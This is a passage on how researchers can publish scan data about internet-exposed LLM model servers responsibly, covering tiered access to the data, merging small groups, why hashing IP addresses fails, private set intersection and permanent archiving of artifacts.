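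A report should withhold server addresses even if attackers already have them. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* warns anyone running an exposed model server that they are probably on someone's list, and Lenhard reports that the first malicious request reached Vectoral's decoys within five hours. But a research dataset would be more useful to a thief than a raw scan, because the researchers have removed most of the decoys and recorded which servers have large models and stay online. It would also help thieves who couldn't run a scan themselves. Other researchers would lose little, since many of the addresses will be out of date by the time another team wants to use them.

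| Material | Who should get it |
| --- | --- |
| Queries, code, filter rules, scan dates and the scanner's own addresses | Everyone |
| Counts by country, network type and model, with small groups merged | Everyone |
| Records for individual hosts, without addresses, custom names or exact times | Researchers who sign an agreement |
| IP addresses, domain names and raw replies | Only the original team |

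Merging small groups matters because a table row for a single server in a small country, hosting a model named after a bank, could identify the server's owner. A minimum of ten hosts per row would prevent most such cases.

An ordinary hash doesn't protect an IP address, because a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could try every IPv4 address in under five seconds. Random labels solve that problem, but anyone who runs a new scan could still identify a server by matching exact modification times to a live address. Rounding the times to the month and replacing rare model digests with a general category would make such matching much harder.

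Other researchers may still need the raw replies, for example to test a new decoy filter. They could send their code to the original team, which would run it and return only the totals. Two teams can also count the servers they both found without revealing their lists to each other, using one form of a cryptographic technique called private set intersection. The two-scan estimate of missing servers requires this count.

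*Clusters in the Expanse* (2018) is a precedent for publishing most of a dataset and withholding the sensitive part. It released data and code from its IPv6 scans but, by agreement with the university's ethics committee, kept volunteers' addresses out of the public version. Under ACM IMC's rules, a study that did the same could declare partial availability.

The public material should also be stored in a permanent archive. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) checked 104 papers on using AI to confirm software vulnerabilities and found publicly reachable materials for only 59. Two sets were on a site for anonymous peer review, and their links expired between the check and the attempt to download them. *Artifact Badging and Sharing for Accepted Contributions*, from the distributed systems conference DEBS, tells authors to use an archive such as Zenodo, Figshare or Dryad. GitHub doesn't qualify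 because authors can change the files later. Hou and colleagues' FOFA queries are on GitHub, so the team should also deposit a fixed copy in an archive.
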